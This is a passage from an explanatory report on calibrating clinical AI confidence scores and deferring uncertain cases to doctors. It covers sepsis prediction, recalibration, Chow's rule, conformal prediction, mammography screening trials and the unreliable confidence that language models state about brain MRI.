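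Lowering confidence can worsen calibration at the original hospital, where the scores may not have been too high. Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between calibration on the original data and on shifted data in five of the eight tasks, including three of the medical ones. Averaging several networks improved calibration on both. When networks were averaged, correcting each one first worked best on shifted data, and using the texture photographs often made calibration worse.

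### When practice changes

Some scores predict events that depend on what doctors do. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, so the score partly reflected what a doctor already suspected.

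In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports an AUROC of 63%, compared with 76–83% on Epic's fact sheet. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all stays, and it was poorly calibrated. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers didn't think Epic had made an error in its analysis. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the university used a clinical definition. Billing habits differ between hospitals, so a score that predicts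 a billing code can change its meaning even if the patients are the same.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits. At all four health systems, it ranked patients better than the original, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The team chose each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

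| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth, even though all four had tuned the model locally. As with the tuberculosis score in Manila, doctors can't read the number as a percentage. At Emory, only 25% of the patients who reached the threshold of 37 had sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) state in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score is "not an absolute probability". They ran the untuned version at three hospitals around Boston with Epic's suggested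 starting threshold of 25, and 14.5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis.

Once doctors see the alerts, the alerts can alter the outcome they predict. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can therefore appear correct because it prompted those orders. It can also appear false if it led to early treatment that prevented organ damage. Sepsis rates at the four health systems didn't change significantly after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect of prompted orders was small.

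Hospital policy can shift a score in the same way. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* presents a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after aortic surgery. The model was almost perfectly calibrated on its original patients but underestimated the risk at a second hospital, where roughly 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% stayed unusually long. The paper suggests different care pathways and discharge policies as likely reasons. If so, a model that had worked well for years could develop a similar error after its hospital changed its discharge policy.

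### Recalibrating on local patients

Local recalibration fits a correction to the scores using local patients whose diagnoses are known. The usual form is Platt scaling:

log-odds of corrected score = a + b × log-odds of original score.

The intercept, a, raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk. The slope, b, spreads the scores out or pulls them together. A calibrated model needs no correction, so a is 0 and b is 1. The screening clinic in the Bayes example needs an intercept of −2.5 and no change in slope.

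Average risk is often what varies most between hospitals. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* tested a model on each hospital in turn after fitting it on the others. The AUROC and calibration slope were consistent across hospitals, but the gap between average predicted and actual risk varied, mainly because of one hospital with few patients.

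The average score can also be right while individual scores are wrong. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts long stays in intensive care after heart bypass surgery. On 5,972 external patients, the average predicted risk was within 5% of the true rate, but the calibration slope was 0.634 and the intercept was −0.341. Together, these mean that patients with a predicted risk of 90% had an actual risk of about 74%. Recalibration can correct that prediction, but it can't restore the AUROC, which had fallen from 0.77 to 0.65, because a correction with a positive slope leaves patients in the same order of risk.

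The number of local patients needed depends mostly on what share of them have the condition the model predicts. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* calculated that externally validating a model for heart complications of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, required at least 330 patients, including 33 with complications. At a clinic where only 2% of patients have the predicted condition, finding 33 cases would take about 1,650 patients. Much smaller samples can be almost useless for estimating the slope. *Preoperative MRI features and clinical factors for predicting early recurrence* estimated a slope of 2.7 from 62 external patients with liver cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 46.4.

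The same number of labels gives different results at different hospitals. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) estimated how often two AI models agreed with reference diagnoses at three institutions. With 200 local labels, nearly every estimation method had a calibration error below 0.03 in three of the six combinations of model and institution. In the other three, the error depended much more on the method.

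Recalibration corrects well for a change in disease rate because the change multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. A change in how the images look is harder to correct because patients with very different risks can get the same score. Suppose 100 patients at a new hospital have a score of 0.80. Fifty were X-rayed on a familiar scanner, and 40 of them have the disease. The other 50 were X-rayed on a portable scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy, and only 10 of them have it. Recalibration changes all 100 scores to 0.50, which is correct on average but wrong for both groups, whose true rates are 80% and 20%. Correcting the scores separately for each scanner would solve this, if the hospital knows that the scanner is the cause and has enough labelled cases from each.

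Resetting the breast tissue classifiers' thresholds on local slides only partly restored their performance. With 20 to 100 slides and a target of catching 90% of abnormal tissue, the share of benign slides they cleared rose from 0–7% to 14–45%. Part of that gain came from accepting more missed cases, and all four classifiers still cleared fewer benign slides than they had on the development data.

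## Can confidence decide which cases go to a doctor?

Confidence can decide which cases go to a doctor if wrong answers usually score lower than right ones and doctors do better than the classifier on the cases they receive. Neither condition is guaranteed. Even when both hold, some wrong answers score as high as right ones, so no threshold can separate them.

### What an error costs and what a deferral costs

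A clinic can work out its threshold from two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and passing a case to a doctor costs c, a smaller number that covers the doctor's time and the patient's wait. If the classifier's answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Accepting is cheaper than deferring when

1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who developed it in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. If an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, c is 1/20 and the threshold is 0.95. The hypothetical X-ray clinic's threshold of 0.9 makes sense if an error is ten times as bad. If each deferral counts as 1 and each error as 10, the clinic's 200 deferrals and 16 accepted errors total 360. The total would be 1,000 if the clinic accepted all 1,000 cases, because the AI is wrong on 100 of them, and also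 1,000 if it deferred them all.

The rule needs a calibrated score, whether an image classifier produces it or a language model writes it in its answer. If answers with a score of 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, the expected loss from accepting them is three times the loss from deferring them.

The rule also assumes that the doctor is always right. If the doctor gets the case wrong with probability h, the expected loss from deferral is c + h. With c at 0.05 and h at 0.10, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.85. Cases that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. The classifier would have made 84 errors on the clinic's 200 deferred X-rays. If doctors misread 20% of those X-rays, they make 40 errors, and the clinic's total falls from 100 to 56 instead of to 16.

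### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the results of using every possible confidence threshold. To draw it, a researcher sorts the cases from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and plots the error rate among the accepted cases (the selective risk) against the share accepted (the coverage). The X-ray clinic's curve shows an error rate of 2% at 80% coverage and 10% at full coverage. If the scores were random, the curve would be roughly flat at 10%.

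The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier gets four of five X-rays right and its one mistake has the fourth-highest confidence score. Adding the X-rays from highest score to lowest gives selective risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/5, which average 0.09. The area would be 0.46 if the mistake had the highest score. Perfect ranking would put the mistake last, but the area would still be 0.04 because the mistake counts at full coverage. Subtracting that minimum from 0.09 leaves 0.05, the part that comes from poor ranking.

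A smaller area doesn't guarantee a better result at a particular clinic, because two curves can cross and a clinic uses only one point on each.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a recalibration that preserves the order can't improve it. With two categories, temperature scaling always preserves the order, because the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits and a larger gap stays larger after division. With three or more categories, the order can change, as it does for these two X-rays:

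| | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray A | 8, 7, 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| X-ray B | 1.8, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

X-ray A has one strong alternative diagnosis, and X-ray B has two weaker ones. Correcting the model's confidence by raising the temperature gives weak alternatives more weight, so confidence falls more for B than for A. A clinic that sends only the less confident case to a doctor would send A before the correction and B after it, which could be a better or worse choice.

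Correcting for a different disease rate can change the order of cases by confidence, even with two categories. In the screening clinic, where 2% of patients have the disease instead of 20%, a 95% score for "disease" becomes 61%, while a 90% score for "healthy" becomes 99%. The order of patients by disease risk stays the same, but because their order by confidence changes, the correction can improve the curve.

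### How many errors deferral catches

*Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (Khan and Ahmad, 2026) tested deferral on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions in eight categories. Khan and Ahmad trained their system on 70% of the images, set the deferral thresholds on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%. The system runs three networks 30 times each with dropout and combines the results into one uncertainty score. Deferring the most uncertain 10% of cases raised accuracy on the rest from 89.7% to 93.2%, and deferring 20% raised it to 95.1%.

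Out of 1,000 images, the first 100 deferrals would remove about 42 of 103 errors, and the next 100 would remove about 22. Deferring 100 images at random would remove about 10 errors. These counts are approximate because the 89.7% is a balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight regardless of how many images it contains.

The table shows how often the system mislabelled each type of cancer among the cases it still decided.

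| Cancer | No deferral | 10% deferred | 20% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 13.8% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 7.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 14.3% | 10.6% | 7.9% |

Even when the system sent a fifth of all cases to a doctor, it mislabelled about one in 15 of the melanomas it kept. Some wrong answers had high confidence. A threshold high enough to catch them would also send doctors the many right answers that score just as high. An attacker could create more of these errors by raising the confidence of wrong answers.

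All the images came from one collection, so the study doesn't show whether the thresholds would work in another clinic. It also gives deferral results only for its own system, which took 418.5 milliseconds per image. A single standard network took 8.7 milliseconds, and its confidence score might have deferred cases nearly as well.

Confident errors can make a threshold almost useless. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained 50 networks for each diagnosis and measured uncertainty by how evenly the networks' votes were split. When the task was to identify heart attacks from hospital discharge summaries, the strictest possible threshold deferred 60% of patients to a doctor. All 50 networks agreed on the other 40%, so no threshold could defer those patients, even when every network was wrong. The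 method was unusable for another task, predicting from hospital records whether patients had certain long-term illnesses, because so many of the wrong predictions were near-certain.

Part of this limit comes from counting votes, which ignores how high each network's probability is. Fifty networks can all vote "heart attack" with probabilities anywhere from 51% to 99%, so their average probability would separate some patients who get the same unanimous vote.

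### Networks that learn to defer

In learned deferral, developers add "defer" to the network's list of categories and train it with penalties for both wrong answers and deferrals. In principle, the network can then learn to send a case to a doctor when the doctor is more likely to be right, not just when the network's confidence is low. That requires training cases that doctors have also diagnosed. Liu and colleagues instead used the same penalty for every deferral, which amounts to assuming that all cases are equally easy for a doctor.

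Their method feeds the 50 networks' probabilities, along with two measures of uncertainty, into a further network that gives either a diagnosis or "defer". They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of sick patients found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. For fluid around the lungs, the method reached an F1 score of 0.96 while deferring 36% of patients. Learned deferral without the uncertainty measures had to defer 69% to reach the same score. But for heart attacks, the simple vote threshold did almost as well. It deferred 51% of patients to reach 0.90, compared with 49% for the new method.

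*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) reports worse results from the same method. The study compared it and one other form of learned deferral with five uncertainty measures on 101,442 photographs of the retina. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Both learned methods deferred the right images at first, but performance declined once one deferred more than about 15% of cases and the other more than about 40%. Small changes in the cost setting produced large changes in the deferral rate, and each new setting required training another model.

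Liu and colleagues' method also learned a shortcut in this test, mostly deferring images with glaucoma whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Sending probable glaucoma to a doctor is harmless in itself, and many clinics would want it. The danger is that no doctor would see the remaining glaucoma cases, which are probably the ones the network classifies as healthy. Liu and colleagues had trained and tested on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, which may be why they didn't report this problem.

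For three of the five uncertainty measures, including the plain softmax score, deferring more images made the model more accurate on the rest. SWAG, which samples several versions of a network from the weights it passed through in training, performed best on artificially noisy images. With dropout sampling, accuracy fell as more images were deferred. The uncertainty values were also bunched close to zero, so a tiny change in the threshold could defer every image.

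Wundram and Baumgartner tested only two learned methods on one disease, so they haven't settled which approach is better. Their results suggest that before adopting a specialised method, a clinic should compare it with the plain confidence score. On photographs from a camera missing from the training data, none of the models classified well enough for deferral to be worth testing.

### Separate thresholds for ruling disease in and out

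Chow's rule, as stated above, treats all errors alike, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a clinic weights outcomes by how bad they are, with D for a deferral, N for a missed disease and F for a false alarm. It should rule disease out when the probability of disease is below D / N and rule it in when the probability is above 1 − D / F. If a missed cancer is as bad as 100 deferrals and a false alarm is as bad as 10, the software can clear patients with a risk below 1%, flag those with a risk above 90% and send the rest to a doctor.

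*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SA-ROC, that sets these two cut-offs from reliability targets instead of costs. Doctors might require that 95% of the patients the software flags have cancer and that 99% of those it clears do not. The method then searches past cases for cut-offs that meet both targets. Cases that score between the two cut-offs fall in a "Gray Zone" and are left for human review.

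The team applied SA-ROC to two breast cancer programs cleared by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, using 1,000 past mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. Program 1 ranked the cases better overall, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.882 for program 2. But when the programs had to miss no cancers, program 2 could clear 290 women and program 1 only 167. AUROC reflects the ranking of all the cases, while the cut-off for missing no cancers depends only on the cancer with the lowest score, so one unusual cancer can greatly reduce the number of women a program clears.

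The result is therefore fragile. Kim and colleagues chose the cut-offs and counted the missed cancers on the same 1,000 mammograms, so the count was guaranteed to be zero. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling those mammograms, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 87 to 150 for the difference of 123 women. But resampling can't produce a cancer that scores lower than any in the collection, and the team acknowledges that cut-offs near 100% may be unstable.

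The targets also depend on how common the disease is. Cancer was present in 40% of these mammograms, but screening programmes find it in only about 0.6% of women. If 95% of flagged patients had cancer in the study, then by Bayes' rule only about 15% would have it in a screening programme, assuming the scores of women with and without cancer stay the same. Cleared patients would also be less likely to have cancer, because fewer of the women screened have it.

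A program can also meet its target on average while clearing risky cases near the cut-off. Suppose it clears 800 patients, of whom 1% are sick. It could clear another 100, of whom 10% are sick, and still meet a target of 98% accuracy, since 18 of the 900 would be sick. Chow's rule would probably defer those 100, because it is applied to the risk of each case.

### Putting a guarantee on a threshold

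A clinic that has seen no errors above its threshold can't conclude that there will be none. If the true error rate among accepted cases is r, the chance of checking n random accepted cases and finding no errors is

(1 − r)^n.

With r at 5% and n at 59, this is 4.8%. A clinic that checks 59 accepted cases and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. To say the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 cases without an error. If it finds one error, it needs 93 cases for the 5% limit and 473 for the 1% limit. In the X-ray clinic, 16 of 800 accepted answers were wrong, an observed error rate of 2%, so the clinic can say with the same confidence that the true rate is below about 3%.

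The calculation is valid only if the clinic fixes the threshold before it looks at these cases. If it tries 20 thresholds and keeps one that produced no errors, luck may explain the result. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false assurance equally among the 20 attempts. Each threshold then needs 117 error-free cases instead of 59 to support an error rate below 5%.

For rare diseases, a guarantee should limit the share of cases that the program misses, rather than its overall error rate. If 0.6% of women have breast cancer, a program that clears everyone has an error rate below 1% but misses every cancer. Showing with 95% confidence that a program misses fewer than 1% of cancers takes 299 cancers without a miss, which would require screening roughly 50,000 women. In the SA-ROC study, the cut-off was the lowest score among 400 cancers, so the same formula gives 95%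 confidence that fewer than 0.75% of cancers from the same population would score below it.

A clinic that accepts answers without review also has to look for errors among them, because otherwise it will learn of one only if the patient comes back sick. It can do this by sending a random sample of accepted cases to doctors. If the true error rate were 2%, checking 299 cases would almost certainly find at least one error, provided the doctors can recognise it. They would need years of follow-up to recognise a missed cancer that isn't yet visible.

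A guarantee also stops holding when the patients or equipment change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system in England's National Health Service, first on 115,973 past mammograms and then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites.

 That evaluation found that the new cases differed enough from the old ones for the thresholds to need recalibration.

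### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single label, and attaches a guarantee to that list. The list is longer when the classifier is less certain. As Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction*, the method's main attraction is that the guarantee doesn't depend on the model being correct or on the data following any particular distribution.

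A clinic that wants its lists to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time could proceed as follows:

1. It collects 99 labelled cases that the classifier hasn't seen.
2. For each case, it subtracts the probability the classifier gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A large result means the classifier did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

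An X-ray with probabilities of 0.67 for pneumonia, 0.24 for fluid around the lung and 0.09 for healthy would get the list "pneumonia or fluid".

The guarantee holds because the new patient is another draw from the same population. The new patient's result, if the clinic could calculate it, would be equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the sorted results. In at least 90 of those positions, it is no larger than the 90th smallest, so the true diagnosis is on the list. Researchers call this a coverage guarantee, where "coverage" means how often the list includes the true diagnosis, not the share of cases a clinic accepts.

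The 90% guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a typical form of a disease and their lists contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time, while the other 100 have an unusual form and their lists contain it only 45% of the time. The average is still 90%. A clinic can calibrate separately for groups it can identify in advance, but no method can guarantee 90% for every patient without further assumptions or lists too long to be useful. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases, so with 99 cases, the true figure for a particular clinic would typically be about three percentage points above or below 90%.

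If a clinic accepts the cases whose list contains only one diagnosis and defers the rest to a doctor, the guarantee doesn't cover the accepted cases separately. Suppose there are only two possible labels and 500 of 1,000 patients get a list with both. Those lists are always right, so all 100 permitted mistakes can fall among the 500 accepted cases, an error rate of 20%. Lu and colleagues consider a list with both labels of little practical value and used selective prediction instead. A clinic that wants to limit errors among accepted cases should test those cases directly, as in the calculation with 59 and 299.

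Conformal prediction also fails when new patients no longer resemble the calibration cases. Tampering with images has the same effect, although some versions of the method allow for perturbations up to a fixed size.

### Screening programmes that sort by score

The largest real-world tests of sorting by score come from breast screening. In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The program, Vara MG, gave each examination a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looked. The developers had set two thresholds on past German data:

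- Below the lower threshold, the program tagged the examination "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. They aimed to tag about 60% of examinations.
- Above the upper threshold, which they set to catch about 1.5%, the program showed an alert if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious.

For everything in between, the program showed no prediction. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the score never replaced a reader.

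Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment. This was an increase of 17.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. They recalled about the same share of women for further tests in both groups. In the group with the program, radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting an alert. They rejected slightly more than half of the alerts they saw, and only follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

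The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the program. Some used it for the "normal" examinations and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations, and several checks gave similar results, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

PRAIM also suggests what might happen if nobody read the "normal" examinations. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged "normal", or about one in 5,800, which made up 1.6% of all the cancers they found. In a simulation where these examinations went unread, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without the program, and recalls fell by 15%. The simulation can't count cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed.

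The "normal" tag itself may have made the readers look less carefully. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 "normal" examinations with the program and 2.3 per 10,000 without it. The numbers are small, however, and chance or the radiologists' choice of cases could also explain the difference.

MASAI, the Swedish trial described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, did assign women at random. Its AI program, Transpara, placed about a tenth of examinations at each level from 1 to 10, so a score of 10 meant "among the riskiest tenth", not a particular probability of cancer. Only examinations at level 10 went to a second radiologist. Radiologists could see every score, and the program marked suspicious areas at levels 8 to 10. It also flagged the riskiest 1%, and the trial instructed radiologists to recall those women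 unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it. The number of readings fell by 44.2%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Gommers and colleagues reported a lower rate of cancers found between screenings, but this result is less certain. The rate was 0.88 times that in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth. The trial's limit for an acceptable increase was 20%. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless cancers.

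Both studies tested a whole workflow, not the score alone. To isolate the effect of the sorting, MASAI would have needed a group whose radiologists received the sorted lists but didn't see the scores or marks.

The score may not be reliable enough to use without a radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version put 93.5% of screen-detected cancers at level 10, up from 87.1%, but both versions put only about 45% of cancers found between screenings at that level. More than half of the cancers found between screenings would therefore have gone to a single reader in MASAI. Many of them may not have been visible at screening, in which case a second reader wouldn't have helped either.

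### When deferral falls unevenly on patient groups

A single confidence threshold can send far more patients from one group to a doctor than from another. Classifiers tend to give lower confidence scores to patients from groups that are rare in their training data, so those patients are more likely to wait for a human decision. If a group's scores are too high, the clinic accepts wrong answers in cases it should have sent to a doctor.

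Deferral can even raise the error rate for one group while lowering it overall. In this invented example, a skin classifier reads 100 images from patients with light skin and 100 from patients with dark skin:

| | Errors before deferral | Accepted | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 | 2 (2.2%) |
| Dark skin | 15 of 100 (15%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| All | 20 of 200 (10%) | 150 | 14 (9.3%) |

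The confidence scores rank the answers badly for patients with dark skin, so deferral removes 37 right answers and only 3 wrong ones. This problem isn't visible in the overall figure. Khan and Ahmad warn that most of the ISIC 2019 images show light skin, but they didn't test their deferral thresholds separately by skin tone.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine whether uneven deferral could be unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom. They compare hiding uncertain predictions from the human decision-maker with showing them alongside a warning. They argue that both could break the law even though the threshold is the same for everyone. However, they argue that a warning is easier to defend because it doesn't deprive anyone of the prediction. They are unsure whether warnings lead to better decisions.

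Their examples are loan applications and the risk of reoffending, where a human reviewer has no more information about the future than the model has. A doctor can examine the patient or order another test, so deferral may be an advantage in medicine if the doctor is available soon. If the wait is several weeks, deferral could delay a cancer diagnosis, and this would most affect the patients for whom the classifier already works worst.

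A clinic can look for these problems by comparing deferral rates, waiting times and errors among accepted cases for each group. It could also set a separate threshold for each group to bring the error rates closer together, but each group would then need its own data to support the statistical guarantees. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, the clinic would need 299 accepted cases from each group with no errors among them, which may be hard to collect for groups that were rare in the training data.

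## Can a language model's stated confidence be trusted?

The confidence a language model states in its answer, such as "pneumonia, 90% confident", is usually a poor guide to which of its medical answers are wrong. The model produces the "90" as it produces any other word, by predicting what text should come next, so the number may not match how often such answers are right. A few models' figures are good enough for deciding which cases to leave to a clinician, but clinics can find out whether a model is one of them only by testing it on their own questions and patients.

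### Four ways to get a score

| Source of the score | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a figure with its answer | A chat window |
| Token probabilities | The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and software reads the values for the answer | A service that returns these probabilities |
| Agreement | Someone asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers match | Several times the computation |
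| Probe | A small classifier uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right | Access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong |

A clinician using a chatbot normally sees only the model's stated confidence. Hospital software often has to rely on it too, because many commercial services don't return token probabilities (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026, *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*).

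A model's stated confidence can leave out information that its internal probabilities contain. In the simulated consultations of *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5 almost every time. The rating barely differed between the fifth of conversations with the lowest internal probability for that diagnosis and the fifth with the highest. But the internal probability predicted how likely models were to abandon the diagnosis when the patient disagreed without suggesting an alternative. They abandoned 75% of their least certain diagnoses and 46% of their most certain ones.

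### No safe threshold on brain scans

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested stated confidence as a signal for when to defer, using 3,888 brain MRI slices. Of these, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. The team used eight vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. All eight were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model received one slice at a time, answered whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

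None of the models reached a balanced accuracy of 70% on the patients' slices, where guessing would give 50%. Their average stated confidence nevertheless ranged from 67% to 96%. MedGemma-4B, which Google trained on medical data, averaged 95% confidence while missing 58% of the lesions.

The team then tried every threshold on the patients' slices, already knowing which answers were right, so the results are the best these scores could have achieved. With errors limited to 5%, no threshold accepted any slices from any model. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of the slices, and no other model kept more than 2.5%. With a 20% limit, Qwen3.6-27B kept 57.8% and Gemma-4-12B kept 48.3%, but none of the other six kept more than 3.4%.

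Confidence also varied little with how hard lesions were to see. Qwen3.6-27B was nearly twice as likely to find the largest lesions as the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 95% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

### Why the link between confidence and correctness can reverse

A model's stated confidence can seem to indicate when its answers are right simply because it is higher for one answer than for the other. Suppose a model always states 95% confidence with "tumour" and 85% with "no tumour", and wrongly reports a tumour in a third of tumour-free slices. It classifies 1,000 slices from patients, 700 of which show a tumour, and 900 slices from healthy volunteers.

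| Answer | Stated confidence | Right among patients | Right among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tumour" | 95% | 400 of 500 (80%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| "No tumour" | 85% | 200 of 500 (40%) | 600 of 600 (100%) |

Among the patients, the model's confidence averages 91.7% when it is right and 87.5% when it is wrong, so the score looks informative. Among the volunteers, its confidence is always 85% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. The model treats tumour-free slices the same way in both groups, but with a 90% confidence threshold, 20% of the accepted answers are wrong among the patients and 100% among the volunteers.

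Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate this effect from real knowledge of errors by splitting the covariance between confidence and correctness. The covariance is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence and negative when they tend to have lower confidence:

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + q Cov(c, z | "tumour") + (1 − q) Cov(c, z | "no tumour").

Here c is the stated confidence, z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the share of "tumour" answers. The average confidences for "tumour" and "no tumour" are μ₁ and μ₀, and the shares of those answers that are right are PPV and NPV. The part of the formula before the first plus sign depends only on which answer the model gave:

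| | q(1 − q) | μ₁ − μ₀ | PPV − NPV | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | +0.010 |
| Volunteers | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.022 |

The rest of the formula measures whether confidence separates right from wrong among identical answers. It is zero here because the model always states the same confidence for a given answer. If right "tumour" answers among the patients averaged 97% and wrong ones 87%, their overall average would still be 95%, but the covariance would rise by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.008. A clinic could then use the score to pick out the "tumour" answers that are more likely to be right. Testing on healthy volunteers cannot measure this ability, because all their "tumour" answers are wrong and all their "no tumour" answers are right.

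Gemma-4-12B behaved much like the invented model. Across all the slices, its average confidence was 96.9% when it correctly reported a tumour and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. When it reported no tumour, its average confidence was 90.5% whether it was right or wrong. For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in patients and volunteers, although for some it was close to zero.

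The two groups also differed in their scanners, and only the patients' images had the skull removed. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues therefore recalculated the results using the patients' slices alone, changing only the share that showed a lesion. At the actual share of 70%, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were wrong, but if only 10% of slices showed a lesion, 81% of those answers would be wrong.

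A clinic can sometimes do better by ignoring the confidence score. With a 20% error limit, accepting every "tumour" answer from Gemma-4-12B would cover 51.9% of the patients' slices, compared with 48.3% using the best confidence threshold. For MedGemma-4B, accepting every "tumour" answer would cover 35.2%, compared with zero using the best threshold. Confidence did help in a few cases. With a 10% error limit, Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were too unreliable to accept as a whole, but a confidence threshold kept 24.4% of slices, so it must have selected slices with more reliable answers.

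The test may have made the models look worse than they would in a clinic. The models received a single slice, whereas a radiologist scrolls through a whole scan. The labels came from outlines of tumour and treatment-related changes based on several types of MRI, so some lesions may not have been visible in the image shown. The team repeated the analysis for four models, using only lesions of at least 4 cm² and tumour-free slices at least 1 cm from any outline. No threshold met the 5% limit even then. But at the 20% limit, the share of slices GLM-4.6V-Flash kept rose from 2.5% to 56%, so results at the looser limits depend heavily on which slices are in the test. The study included no leading proprietary models, which might do better.

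### How many answers a hospital could safely accept

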